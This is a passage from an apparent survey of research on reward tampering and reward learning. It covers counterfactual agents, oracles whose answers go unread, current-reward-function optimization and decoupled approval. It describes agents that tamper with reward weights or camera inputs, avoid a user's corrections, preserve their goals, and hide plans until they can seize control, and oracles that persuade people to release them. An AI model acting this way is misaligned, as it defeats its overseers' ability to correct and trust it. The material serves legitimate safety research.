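When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. If they agree, it earns 9.7 or 0.7, which averages 5.2. If they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3. Each case has a probability of one half, so the agent earns 2.45 on average.

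The counterfactual agent asks the mother in this setup, but its expected reward is only slightly higher than if it took the money without asking (5.0 instead of 4.9). If the penalty per move were above 0.125, it would not ask. Uninfluenceability removes the incentive to avoid an unwelcome answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask.

These experiments are weak evidence about larger systems. They involve only twelve squares and one question, and the agent starts with exact probabilities for the parents' answers. It never has to work out a difficult counterfactual, because the default policy leads directly to one person who gives one answer. Every figure in the table follows from simple arithmetic, so the runs mainly confirm that Q-learning finds the policies the theory predicts.

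The comparison also depends on the default policy, since the default defines the correct answer. Suppose the designers had chosen the father instead. When the parents are known to disagree, the standard agent would behave exactly as before, but its true reward would drop from 9.5 to −0.5. When all four pairs are equally likely, the standard and counterfactual agents would both ask the father, so they would no longer differ. The experiments show what an agent loses by departing from a chosen standard, but they give no reason to prefer the mother's advice.

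### Choosing the default policy

The formula accepts any policy as the default, including useless ones. Doing nothing, which seems the most cautious default, works for the envelope because somebody will write in it anyway, but it fails in the career grid, where the parents speak only when asked. If the default policy asks nobody, the original process leaves both careers at one half in every environment, and so does the counterfactual version. The agent would take the money immediately, even if both parents would have said "doctor". Its learning process would be uninfluenceable, but it would behave exactly like the standard agent that refuses to ask.

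A default policy that asks more questions produces more information, but it may also influence the answers. Everitt and colleagues call the default π^safe and intend it to have as little influence as possible on the user's feedback. If it would have flattered the user or worn them down, the resulting feedback still counts as correct. The agent never needs to carry out the default policy, so the time and effort it would take matter less than the quality of the feedback it would have produced.

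The concert robot in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, which gave everyone a wristband to earn more at the bar, shows that a useful default policy can be a very poor way to act. The robot gets 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 each time it asks to see ID and each time a human, who checks one customer in a hundred, has to correct a wristband. Half the customers are adults, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. Giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99 per customer on average, while giving them only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50.

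The fix is to reward drinks according to whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. Always checking sets the right standard, because adults would get wristbands and teenagers wouldn't, even though it is a terrible policy to follow, with an average reward of −1. The robot then has no incentive to hand out false wristbands, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults. It still doesn't ask for ID, because asking would lower its reward by more than the answer would raise it, so it will mistakenly serve some teenagers who look older.

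### Estimating what would have happened

Everitt and colleagues represent the method with a twin causal influence diagram. Most nodes appear twice, once for what actually happens and once for what would have happened under π^safe. The agent's reward depends on the actual state of the world and the counterfactual reward function. Changing the actual reward function can therefore affect the agent's reward only through what the agent learns from it and then does.

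Their Claim 5 is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. They assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no information about how the world will develop, and scores states of the world, not later versions of the reward function. Claim 5 does not limit how the agent may gather information, so their worry about forceful interrogation remains.

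The accompanying pseudocode shows how much the agent has to predict. For each policy it is considering, the agent

1. predicts the future states and the updates that the user would make to the reward function;
2. uses this full sequence to infer what the user intends;
3. predicts what updates the same user would have made under π^safe;
4. scores the predicted states by those counterfactual reward functions.

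Everitt and colleagues argue that learning which reward function the user would have installed under a default policy can be easier than inferring the intended one directly. Nobody observes the intended reward function, so an agent can't learn from data alone how feedback relates to it, and the designer has to specify this. But a counterfactual agent can observe which reward functions users install in practice. If it can learn what causes those updates, and the causes work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds, it can estimate what the user would have installed. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that has learned how the user makes updates can predict the correction towards diamonds without going to receive it.

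This is a demanding condition. The pseudocode still starts from a prior over intended reward functions and a model of how each leads to updates. The method can also require a lot of computation. The longer an agent has been active, the more its user's life may differ from the life they would have had without it, and nobody can observe that alternative life to check the estimate.

An agent might also gain by replacing the learning program that interprets its feedback, even if the original program was uninfluenceable. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent evaluate its plans by what its *current* learning process would conclude.

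### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

In one related design, the counterfactual world sometimes becomes real, so the system can learn from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study systems that can only answer questions. They pessimistically assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the system, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. If the designers always shut the system down before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to give that persuasive answer, but also no reason to answer well.

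Their counterfactual oracle follows Armstrong's coin-toss design but makes the rewarded case rare. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic program waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle shuts down, unrewarded, before people read its answer. If F is the quantity to predict and o is the answer, the reward is

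R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. The oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the value it expects if nobody sees the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people don't see the predictions, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people do see them, each company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when people read them.

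The remaining error results from removing the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. If the oracle were rewarded for accuracy on published predictions, it could announce a profit of 10.5 for the same company, and the announcement would make that figure come true. For warnings, the counterfactual answer is often more useful anyway. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to stop them from coming true.

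The oracle's safety depends on what happens after an erasure. The program that judges the answers must resist manipulation. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to try the treatment even when they never see the prediction. They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

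*Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) had proposed basing counterfactuals on random events that an AI can't manipulate. In a comment, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the AI's behaviour then depends heavily on what people do in extremely improbable cases. His example is a button that sets off explosives 99.9999% of the time, attached to an AI that plans as if they never go off. When the button fails, people will probably panic and turn the AI off anyway, and the AI will plan for that. Christiano thought that reasonably likely events would work better. For an oracle, this means erasing answers more often, so people can use fewer of them.

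*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this trade-off by erasing answers only in the world model the oracle plans with. People can then read every real answer, but the oracle's model must be right about a world where nobody reads its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the original oracle as a twin diagram like the one for counterfactual reward functions, and predicts that the approach will work for many other incentive problems.

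### When people correct the agent

Suppose a household robot starts vacuuming at three in the morning, and its owner changes its reward function to forbid this. If the robot's default policy is to stand still, the owner would never have needed to make that change. The robot may understand the correction and still ignore it, because it isn't part of the reward function the robot would have been taught under the default. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a counterfactual agent may disregard a real update that the user would not have made under π^safe.

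A more careful default policy might produce more of the relevant feedback, but it can't anticipate everything that people will want to correct. Corrections are useful because people respond to what the agent has done, but this also lets the agent's actions affect which reward function people install. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify at run time to be riggable. The counterfactual construction makes such a process unriggable by treating real corrections only as evidence about hypothetical ones, which greatly reduces their influence on the agent.

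*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* had already described the problem in 2017. It calls the default-policy method "not useful" when humans want an event to give them actual control over the agent. It instead proposes finding random events that the agent can't influence and usually can't distinguish from the event that matters. For the concert robot, a drink counts only if a human has checked the customer's ID. The robot then earns 1 if the ID was valid and loses 1 if it wasn't. Since the robot usually can't tell who has been checked, it has reason to treat every customer properly. In general, once the event that people use for control is certain to happen whatever the agent does, the agent pursues the reward function attached to it. However, the designer has to find a suitable random event, and the concert's random ID checks are unusually convenient.

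Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping the counterfactual process but letting people replace it. The agent would plan as if its present learning process were permanent, so it would have no incentive to prevent a replacement. If the counterfactual learning caused trouble, the user could switch to a process that returns the currently installed reward function. This would restore direct control, but the agent would no longer plan for what it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some "almost unriggable" process could be easier to modify while it runs.

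*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also uses a default policy, but to measure influence. It defines a person's "natural reward evolution" as how their reward function would change if the system did nothing. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution of changes, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition counts someone as influenced whether an assistant changed their mind by giving them accurate information or by deceiving them. A counterfactual agent whose default is to do nothing has the same problem, since it would keep serving the preferences the person would have had without the information.

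## Judging the future by the present reward function

A counterfactual agent may disregard a real correction because it follows the reward function that people would have taught it under a default policy. In a simpler design that needs no hypothetical user, the agent judges its plans at each step by the reward function installed at that moment. If someone installs a different one, the agent uses that from then on. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. In their 2019 paper on tampering, revised in 2021, they work out when this design removes the motive to tamper and compare it with other designs on the grid of rocks and diamonds.

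### Why an ordinary agent changes the weights

The program on this grid initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and the agent can either have it corrected at the user's tile or flip the two weights itself. With x diamonds and y rocks in the goal area, each step pays

- y − x under the initial weights,
- x − y under the intended weights,
- x + y if both weights are +1.

The third amount is never smaller than the other two. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, predicting each one with the weights that will apply when it arrives. The agent therefore flips the diamond weight and avoids the user, whose correction would make rocks lower its total.

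Claim 1 in the paper is the general version, that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. The "may" is needed because an agent gains nothing by tampering if the function already gives every state the maximum reward.

Whether the agent has tampered depends on how the designer interprets the grid. The designer has to identify certain tiles as the reward function and state the conditions under which it should come to match the user's wishes. Here, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or visit the weight tiles. Without those conditions, the grid is a game in which some squares change the score, and an agent that steps on them is playing well.

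*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to much more capable systems. An agent that maximizes its total future reward must also prevent anyone from switching it off or undoing the tampering. It would therefore have reason to hide its plans until it could take control. This is a deduction about an optimal policy, so it applies to a real system only if training produces an agent that pursues total future reward.

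Designers could instead isolate or encrypt the reward program. Everitt and colleagues don't expect these defences to keep working as agents become more capable, so they change the agent's incentives.

### A change to the objective

At step k, an ordinary agent chooses its policy to maximize the expected value of

Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state of the world at step t and Θ_t is the reward function implemented at that step (on the grid, the pair of weights). A current-reward-function agent maximizes

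Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_k).

The only difference is that every future state now gets its score from Θ_k, the function in place when the agent makes its choice.

Suppose the weights are already correct and the agent can either deliver one diamond or flip the rock weight and deliver the diamond with two rocks. The ordinary agent expects a reward of 1 per step from the first plan and 3 from the second. The current-reward-function agent scores the second plan with the present weights, which gives 1 − 2 = −1, so it delivers only the diamond. It would score higher if the present weights were different, but its actions can only affect future weights.

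Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and list Dewey's 2011 paper among later discussions of it. Hibbard reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent judges any change to its utility function by its current function, and makes the change only if it is a strict improvement. He proves that the agent will not change its utility function.

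The agent must be able to evaluate the reward function in hypothetical states, whereas standard reinforcement learning gives it only the reward for its current state. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this ability query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They expect that most algorithms that plan with a model of the world would be fairly easy to adapt, but that algorithms without such a model may be harder.

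They nevertheless tested a version without a model, on an earlier grid where the agent could push around the words that described its reward. The description initially favoured diamonds, but there were more rocks. The current-reward-function agent learned to predict how many rocks and how many diamonds it could bring to the goal area, and maximized whichever the current description rewarded. An ordinary agent soon learned to change the description and received more reward, but the current-reward-function agent did much better at collecting diamonds. The test started with the correct reward function, so it did not show whether an agent would let someone correct a wrong one.

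### Agents that foresee a change of goal

A current-reward-function agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent, and they distinguish two kinds of agent by whether the agent takes this inconsistency into account when it plans.

A *TI-considering* (time-inconsistency-considering) agent predicts that its later choices will follow whatever reward function is in place by then. It works out the best last action for every possible reward function, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. On the grid, it predicts that walking over the user's tile would make it collect diamonds later. Under its present, incorrect weights, each diamond is worth minus one point, so it walks around the user, leaves the weight tiles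 alone and gathers rocks. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that, for this reason, agents would generally try to preserve their goals.

By Claim 2, the only instrumental goal that such an agent may have for the implemented reward function is to preserve it. Preserving it only requires that every policy optimal under the later function is also optimal under the present one, so the agent would have no reason to object if, for example, someone doubled every reward.

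A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will always follow its present reward function. Its later actions will follow whatever function is installed at that time, but its plan does not account for this. Orseau and Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that don't resist interruption. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the implemented reward function. On the grid, the agent sets out for the rocks, walks over the user's tile on the way, has its weights corrected, and then gathers diamonds as intended.

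This good result depends partly on the layout. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting square and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the shortest route to the rocks crosses that tile. If the user had been in a far corner, the same agent would have had no reason to go there and would have kept gathering rocks.

### Three assumptions

Claim 2 rests on the same three assumptions as the claim about counterfactual agents, and Claim 3 needs only the first and third.

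- **Private.** The implemented reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it, since an agent might then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **Uninformative.** The function carries no information about how the world will develop. If it does, a TI-considering agent might alter it because the user's reaction would reveal something useful. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will never see its later reward functions, so it does not have this motive.
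- **State-based.** The function scores states of the world, and the score does not depend on which reward function will be in place. Everitt and colleagues give no failure case, but a function that paid the agent for replacing it would be an obvious one.

They concede that these assumptions will often hold only partly, and suggest judging case by case how much this matters. For example, an agent would not meet the first assumption if its trading partners could inspect its source code.

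### Choosing between the two kinds of agent

A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, but also from the user. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) described a similar choice between a "realistic" agent, which resists modification, and an "ignorant" one, which may damage itself because it doesn't foresee the effects of a change. A designer who is confident in the initial reward function might prefer the realistic agent, but designers usually turn to reward learning because they lack that confidence.

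The choice of learning algorithm may determine whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring, even if no one deliberately chooses between them. SARSA, a standard algorithm, estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, and some variants may naturally behave like TI-considering agents. Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action it currently rates best, which may make it naturally TI-ignoring. Everitt and colleagues draw these tentative conclusions from two earlier analyses.

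A TI-ignoring agent also fails to prepare for corrections that it could foresee. While collecting rocks, it has no reason to avoid pushing a diamond into a corner, where the diamond would get stuck. An agent that is uncertain about its future reward function can plan for several possibilities, and may be more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers can build a TI-ignoring agent by accident, if they have it form its best guess of the user's goal from past data and then score future plans by that guess. To build an agent that plans for learning, they must make the scoring account for what the agent would learn while following each plan.

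### Five agents on one grid

The paper's other designs avoid tampering by making the reward function something the agent can only learn about. A direct learner treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible. An unreliable source in the grid would not change its estimate. The counterfactual agent in this comparison has a default policy of going to the user and staying there, and has already learned how the user makes corrections.

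| Agent | User and weight tiles | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | avoids the user, sets both weights to +1 | diamonds and rocks |
| TI-considering | avoids the user and both weights | rocks |
| TI-ignoring | neither avoids the user nor changes the weights | diamonds |
| counterfactual | predicts what the user would install | diamonds |
| direct learner | visits the user first | diamonds |

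The last three agents succeed under different conditions. The TI-ignoring agent needs no model of the user, but the user has to be on its route. The counterfactual agent needs experience of the user's corrections and a suitable default policy. The direct learner needs correct assumptions about how the user's behaviour reflects the goal. These are predictions from reasoning about optimal agents, and Everitt and colleagues did not compare all five experimentally.

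### Fake diamonds on the camera

None of these designs stops an agent from giving a sound reward function false information. To study this, Everitt and colleagues use a second grid, where the agent and the reward program receive a view of only four squares, above and to the right of the agent. The program gives reward for the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, as if taped to its camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

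An agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. It doesn't need to move any real diamonds. In the causal diagram, this path runs from the agent's action through the observation process to the reward, so by Claim 6 a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function's inputs.

This kind of tampering is hard to define. An agent harmlessly changes what it sees whenever it turns its head. Holding a picture in front of the camera is tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore base their definition on the features that matter to the task, such as where the diamonds are. The agent tampers when it changes how those features relate to its input beyond the range the designer intended.

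If an agent shares its camera with the reward program, tampering with the camera also blinds the agent. This weakens the motive to tamper, because the agent may need accurate observations to earn more reward later. If the reward program has its own camera, the agent can feed it false images without losing any information, so the motive is stronger.

### Rewarding histories or beliefs

One remedy is to make the reward function depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. It can then reward the agent only as long as that history matches a fixed policy. On the second grid, for example, the function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then moves right and then stops. A history-based reward function that avoids input tampering exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task (Claim 7).

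This proves that a solution exists, but it isn't a practical method. A designer who knew the correct policy in such detail could program it without reinforcement learning. A useful reward function has to reward success and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it, which is hard if the agent can influence the evidence of success. A history-based function also can't penalize an agent that has already replaced it, so designers still need one of the earlier methods to protect the function.

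The other remedy, from Hibbard, is to base the agent's reward on its beliefs about the world. An agent that plans with a predictive model keeps a belief state, a summary of what it has inferred from its history. If the agent tapes fake diamonds to its camera, its history includes the taping, so an accurate belief state still represents where the real diamonds are. A reward function applied to this belief state gives no reward for the fakes.

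But the reward function then depends on how the predictive model encodes beliefs. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first encoding will encourage the opposite behaviour when it receives the second, so the agent's goals change even though nothing outside it has changed.

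This is time-inconsistency again, and an agent can again either consider it or ignore it. By Claim 8, a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. Training changes that model too, so such an agent might have reason to resist learning unless someone updates the reward function to match the new encoding. By Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

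Even then, the remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. If it can't, the agent may find beliefs that the reward function wrongly scores as success. The beliefs must also include the facts the task depends on. For a model that learns by predicting observations, representing the real diamonds helps only if some future observation might reveal them. The second grid meets this condition because the agent can clear its camera. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the real diamonds' positions would not help predict anything the agent sees.

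### Incentives and trained behaviour

All nine claims concern the incentives an objective creates for an agent pursuing it. Everitt and colleagues intend them to hold however capable the agent becomes, provided the assumptions are met. The claims do not cover whether the objective is good, so even a TI-ignoring agent may game a badly written reward function.

The claims also do not cover the possibility that training produces a model with a goal different from the designers' objective. In that case, a diagram of the training objective would not describe what the model is trying to do. The claims do not cover side effects either, so an agent with no incentive to change its reward function might still damage it while pursuing something else.

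### Later work on causal incentives

The theory behind the diagrams became more exact while the tampering paper was under revision. An earlier definition of incentives had included things that an agent would like to control but can't. Under that definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could cause this. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) therefore required that the agent's decision be able to affect the thing it would like to control, which is why the path rule starts from a decision.

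A statistically accurate diagram can still misidentify which variable an agent has an incentive to control. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues show this with two diagrams that assign the same probabilities to every outcome, whatever policy the agent follows. Only the diagram with the true causal structure identifies the right variable. A designer who has only observed the system may therefore be unable to tell which diagram to use.

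*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects the path rule to intention. Under the paper's definition, an agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. Otherwise, the agent can cause the outcome only as a side effect.

*MONA* (2025) uses the rule to analyze "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method in which each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper proves that, unlike an ordinary agent, an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its immediate reward, the approval and the state they depend on.

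### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show that current-reward-function optimization is one case of a more general method. They start from parts of the world they call "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state these parts should be in and that deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. A person's political opinions are one example, and the program that issues an agent's reward can be another.

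Their agent judges an action by its effect on reward, leaving out any effect that runs through the delicate part. In its calculations, it replaces the delicate part's real future with a substitute that doesn't depend on the action. They suggest three substitutes:

- the delicate state as it is now;
- the state that a simple rule predicts for it;
- the state it would reach under a trusted default policy.

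Holding the reward function at its present value is the first choice, and counterfactual reward learning is the third.

The paper illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

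If the agent sometimes acts at random, it may push the person into the river by accident. It will then take the short path, because the person is already in the river. Similarly, a TI-ignoring agent on the rocks-and-diamonds grid has no reason to step on a weight tile, but if it does so by accident, it will follow the new weight from then on.

This exposes the earlier designs' shared assumption that the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Without stability, removing an incentive does not make an agent safe. Farquhar and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for a reward program that designers can isolate, but they have no general way to prove it.

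Their experiment with simulated recommender systems tested a case without stability, in which users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific methods slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics.

When effects extend over more than one time step, experiments alone can't isolate the part of an effect that passes through the delicate state. To do the calculation, designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works.

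### A test in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, the "current" reward function is harder to identify because the agent's neural network learns from experience. The network's estimate of what is valuable changes with every update, including updates from rewards that the agent obtained by exploiting a fault. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) addresses this by limiting which experiences the agent may learn from.

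Their method first trains the agent on data without any exploits, so that it learns a model of the reward and an estimate of long-term value. When a new experience brings a reward that differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold, the method

1. trains one copy of the agent on its existing experiences and another with the new one added;
2. simulates how each copy would behave;
3. scores both with the reward model and value estimate that the agent has now;
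4. keeps the new experience only if adding it does not lower the score.

This resembles a TI-considering agent, because it predicts what it will become and judges the result by its present values.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grids and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. Their version of rocks and diamonds has a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary learners exploited the faults, while the new method performed about as well as agents that received the true reward. For comparison, they examined an objective that penalizes an agent for departing from a known safe policy. On rocks and diamonds, no penalty strength made this objective rank the best policy above both the safe policy and the exploiting one in any of the ten runs.

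The look-ahead is essential, because comparing the agent before and after only one update did not reliably prevent exploitation. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value estimate and reward model already favoured the new behaviour. But a much simpler variant, which froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from everything, matched the true-reward agent on five of the seven tasks. Judging the future by an early reward function was therefore enough by itself in most of these tests, though the simple variant failed where that function contained errors.

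If the agent's score for any policy is within ε of the policy's true value, the method is guaranteed to reject an experience when learning from it would reduce the true value by more than 2ε. This is because the errors in the two scores it compares add up to at most 2ε. The guarantee applies to one experience at a time, so it doesn't limit the total loss from many small mistakes.

False inputs remained a problem. On a grid where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, the method worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that was unaffected by the bucket. Most tests also simulated the two copies in the true environment, which a designer outside the laboratory could rarely do. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

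The agent's initial values matter most. In one test without the initial training on clean data, the method did no better than the ordinary learner. Opryshko and colleagues note that the method would not stop an agent from exploiting a reward it had already learned to value, such as the boosts that one agent in a boat-racing game collected repeatedly instead of following the track. They also warn that a bad starting estimate can entrench bad preferences. Their rocks-and-diamonds agent begins with a reward function that correctly prefers diamonds, but on the original grid the initial weights favour rocks, so a method that protects the agent's present values would probably protect the wrong ones.

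## Decoupled approval: feedback on an action other than the one taken

An agent that protects its current values needs good values to begin with. Decoupled approval instead lets people keep teaching the agent throughout training, even though it can corrupt their feedback. At each step, the agent takes one action, asks its supervisor about another, separately sampled action, and learns only from the answer. If the action it took inflates the feedback, the extra approval is credited to the action it asked about. On average, training then gives no advantage to the action that caused the inflation.

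### Why some assumption about corruption is necessary

No agent can learn reliably if there is no limit on how its feedback can be corrupted. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. In one example, a household robot observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

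The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The corruption function changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. It follows that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The robot can't escape this bound by baking cakes instead of going in the shower, because for all it knows the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

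Knowing that corruption is rare doesn't protect an agent enough. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds with at most two corrupt states and many high-reward states, where an agent can still end up in nearly the worst state and stay there. This happens even if the agent treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict an inflated value.

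Feedback about other states can let an agent learn true rewards even when some states are corrupt. Suppose there are two states and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either number could be false, so it can rule out only the case where the true rewards are 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Another agent observes rewards for both states from each state, and gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second both times. Those values could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent knows they are right. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, in which case it can take the majority value.

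Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They count cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game, as one source of such feedback, because a person's choice of action carries information about the states that action leads to. They add that an agent learning this way may systematically misinterpret the person, which is another form of corruption.

### Asking about an action

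The other half of the method comes from Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, begins with the worry that if machines as smart as people pursue their own goals, those goals may shape the future as much as human goals do. Christiano's agent has no goals of its own. *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, defines it as an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection".

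Uesato and colleagues combine the two ideas in a corrupt-feedback decision process, a model that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) set out in *REALab*. One step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends the supervisor a query k.
2. The supervisor's true feedback is δ(s, k).
3. The action moves the world to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

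Because the corruption depends on the new state, the agent's action can corrupt the feedback on that action. For the automated personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the preferences the user had before any manipulation. If the assistant changes what the user says they want, the difference counts as corruption.

With approval feedback, the agent queries the supervisor about a possible action, and the supervisor answers with a number for how good that action would be overall. The numbers only need to put the actions in the supervisor's order of preference. Because the supervisor has already considered each action's later consequences, the agent optimizes approval *myopically*. At each step, it tries to choose the action with the highest expected approval and ignores any approval it might get afterwards.

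The 2017 theorem means that Uesato and colleagues have to restrict the corruption somehow. They assume that it adds the same offset to the answer whatever the question was:

c(s′, k, d) = d + b(s′).

The offset b can be as large as you like, and the agent can bring it about, but it doesn't depend on k.

### A button that adds ten points

Suppose an agent can either help its user or press a button. Helping has an approval of 1 and pressing has an approval of 0, but pressing also adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. If the agent learns from approval of the action it takes, it receives 1 for helping and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. A myopic agent would also learn to press, because the extra points arrive immediately.

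Now suppose the agent draws its action and its query independently from the same policy, and presses the button with probability p. Whichever action it asks about, the possible button press adds 10p to the feedback on average. The average feedback is therefore 1 + 10p for questions about helping and 10p for questions about pressing, so helping is ahead by 1 whatever p is.

A supervisor could get a similar result by rating every proposed action before the agent carries it out, since an action can't corrupt feedback that people have already given. But the agent would then have to wait for a person at every step, while decoupling lets people answer at their own pace. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle uses a similar separation, because nobody reads the answers that train it. Current-reward-function optimization also does this when the agent tests its plans in a learned model instead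 of the world.

### Why the offset cancels

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π so that actions with good feedback become more probable. In the decoupled version, the agent repeats these steps:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k independently from π(· | s).
3. Take the action a, reach s′ and receive the feedback d̃ = δ(s, k) + b(s′).
4. Change θ by α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s).

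Here α sets the size of the change, and moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(k | s) makes k more probable. If k always equaled a, this would be the ordinary algorithm.

Proposition 7 in the paper is that the expected change is the same as if the ordinary algorithm had received uncorrupted approval. To prove it, split the feedback into its two parts:

E[d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′) · ∇ log π(k | s)].

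The first term on the right is the uncorrupted update. In the second, b(s′) depends on the action and on chance, while the gradient depends on the query. The agent drew these independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, E[b(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The last factor is zero:

Σ_k π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the queries have to add up to one, so a bonus that goes equally to every query can't raise them all, and on average it changes none of them. The split into two averages doesn't work for the ordinary algorithm because its query is the action itself, so the offset is large exactly when the gradient points towards pressing the button.

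The proof doesn't require the supervisor to recognize tampering. This is an advantage over methods that rely on penalties, because a capable agent may find forms of tampering that nobody has thought of. However, the result holds only on average. In a single step, the agent may press the button and also ask about pressing it, and that update will favour the button. Large offsets therefore make learning noisy even when they don't bias it. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will reach the best policy, since training may stop at a local optimum.

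### The same idea in Q-learning

Independent draws are not enough to protect Q-learning. Uesato and colleagues simulated the button problem with these same numbers and found that a decoupled Q-learner usually came to prefer the button.

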